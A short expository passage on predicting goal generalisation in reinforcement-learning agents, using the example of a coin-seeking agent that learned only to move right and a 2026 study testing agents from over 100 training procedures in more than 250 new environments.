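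The diagnosis should also predict what the policy will do in cases the experimenter hasn't yet run. For example, an agent that always moves right should run away from a coin placed behind its starting point. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests whether knowing how an agent was trained is enough to predict its behaviour in new environments. The researchers used more than 100 training procedures and tested each resulting agent in over 250 unfamiliar environments. With that many results, they can see how often an explanation holds, whereas a single test like the relocated coin can show only that a failure is possible.
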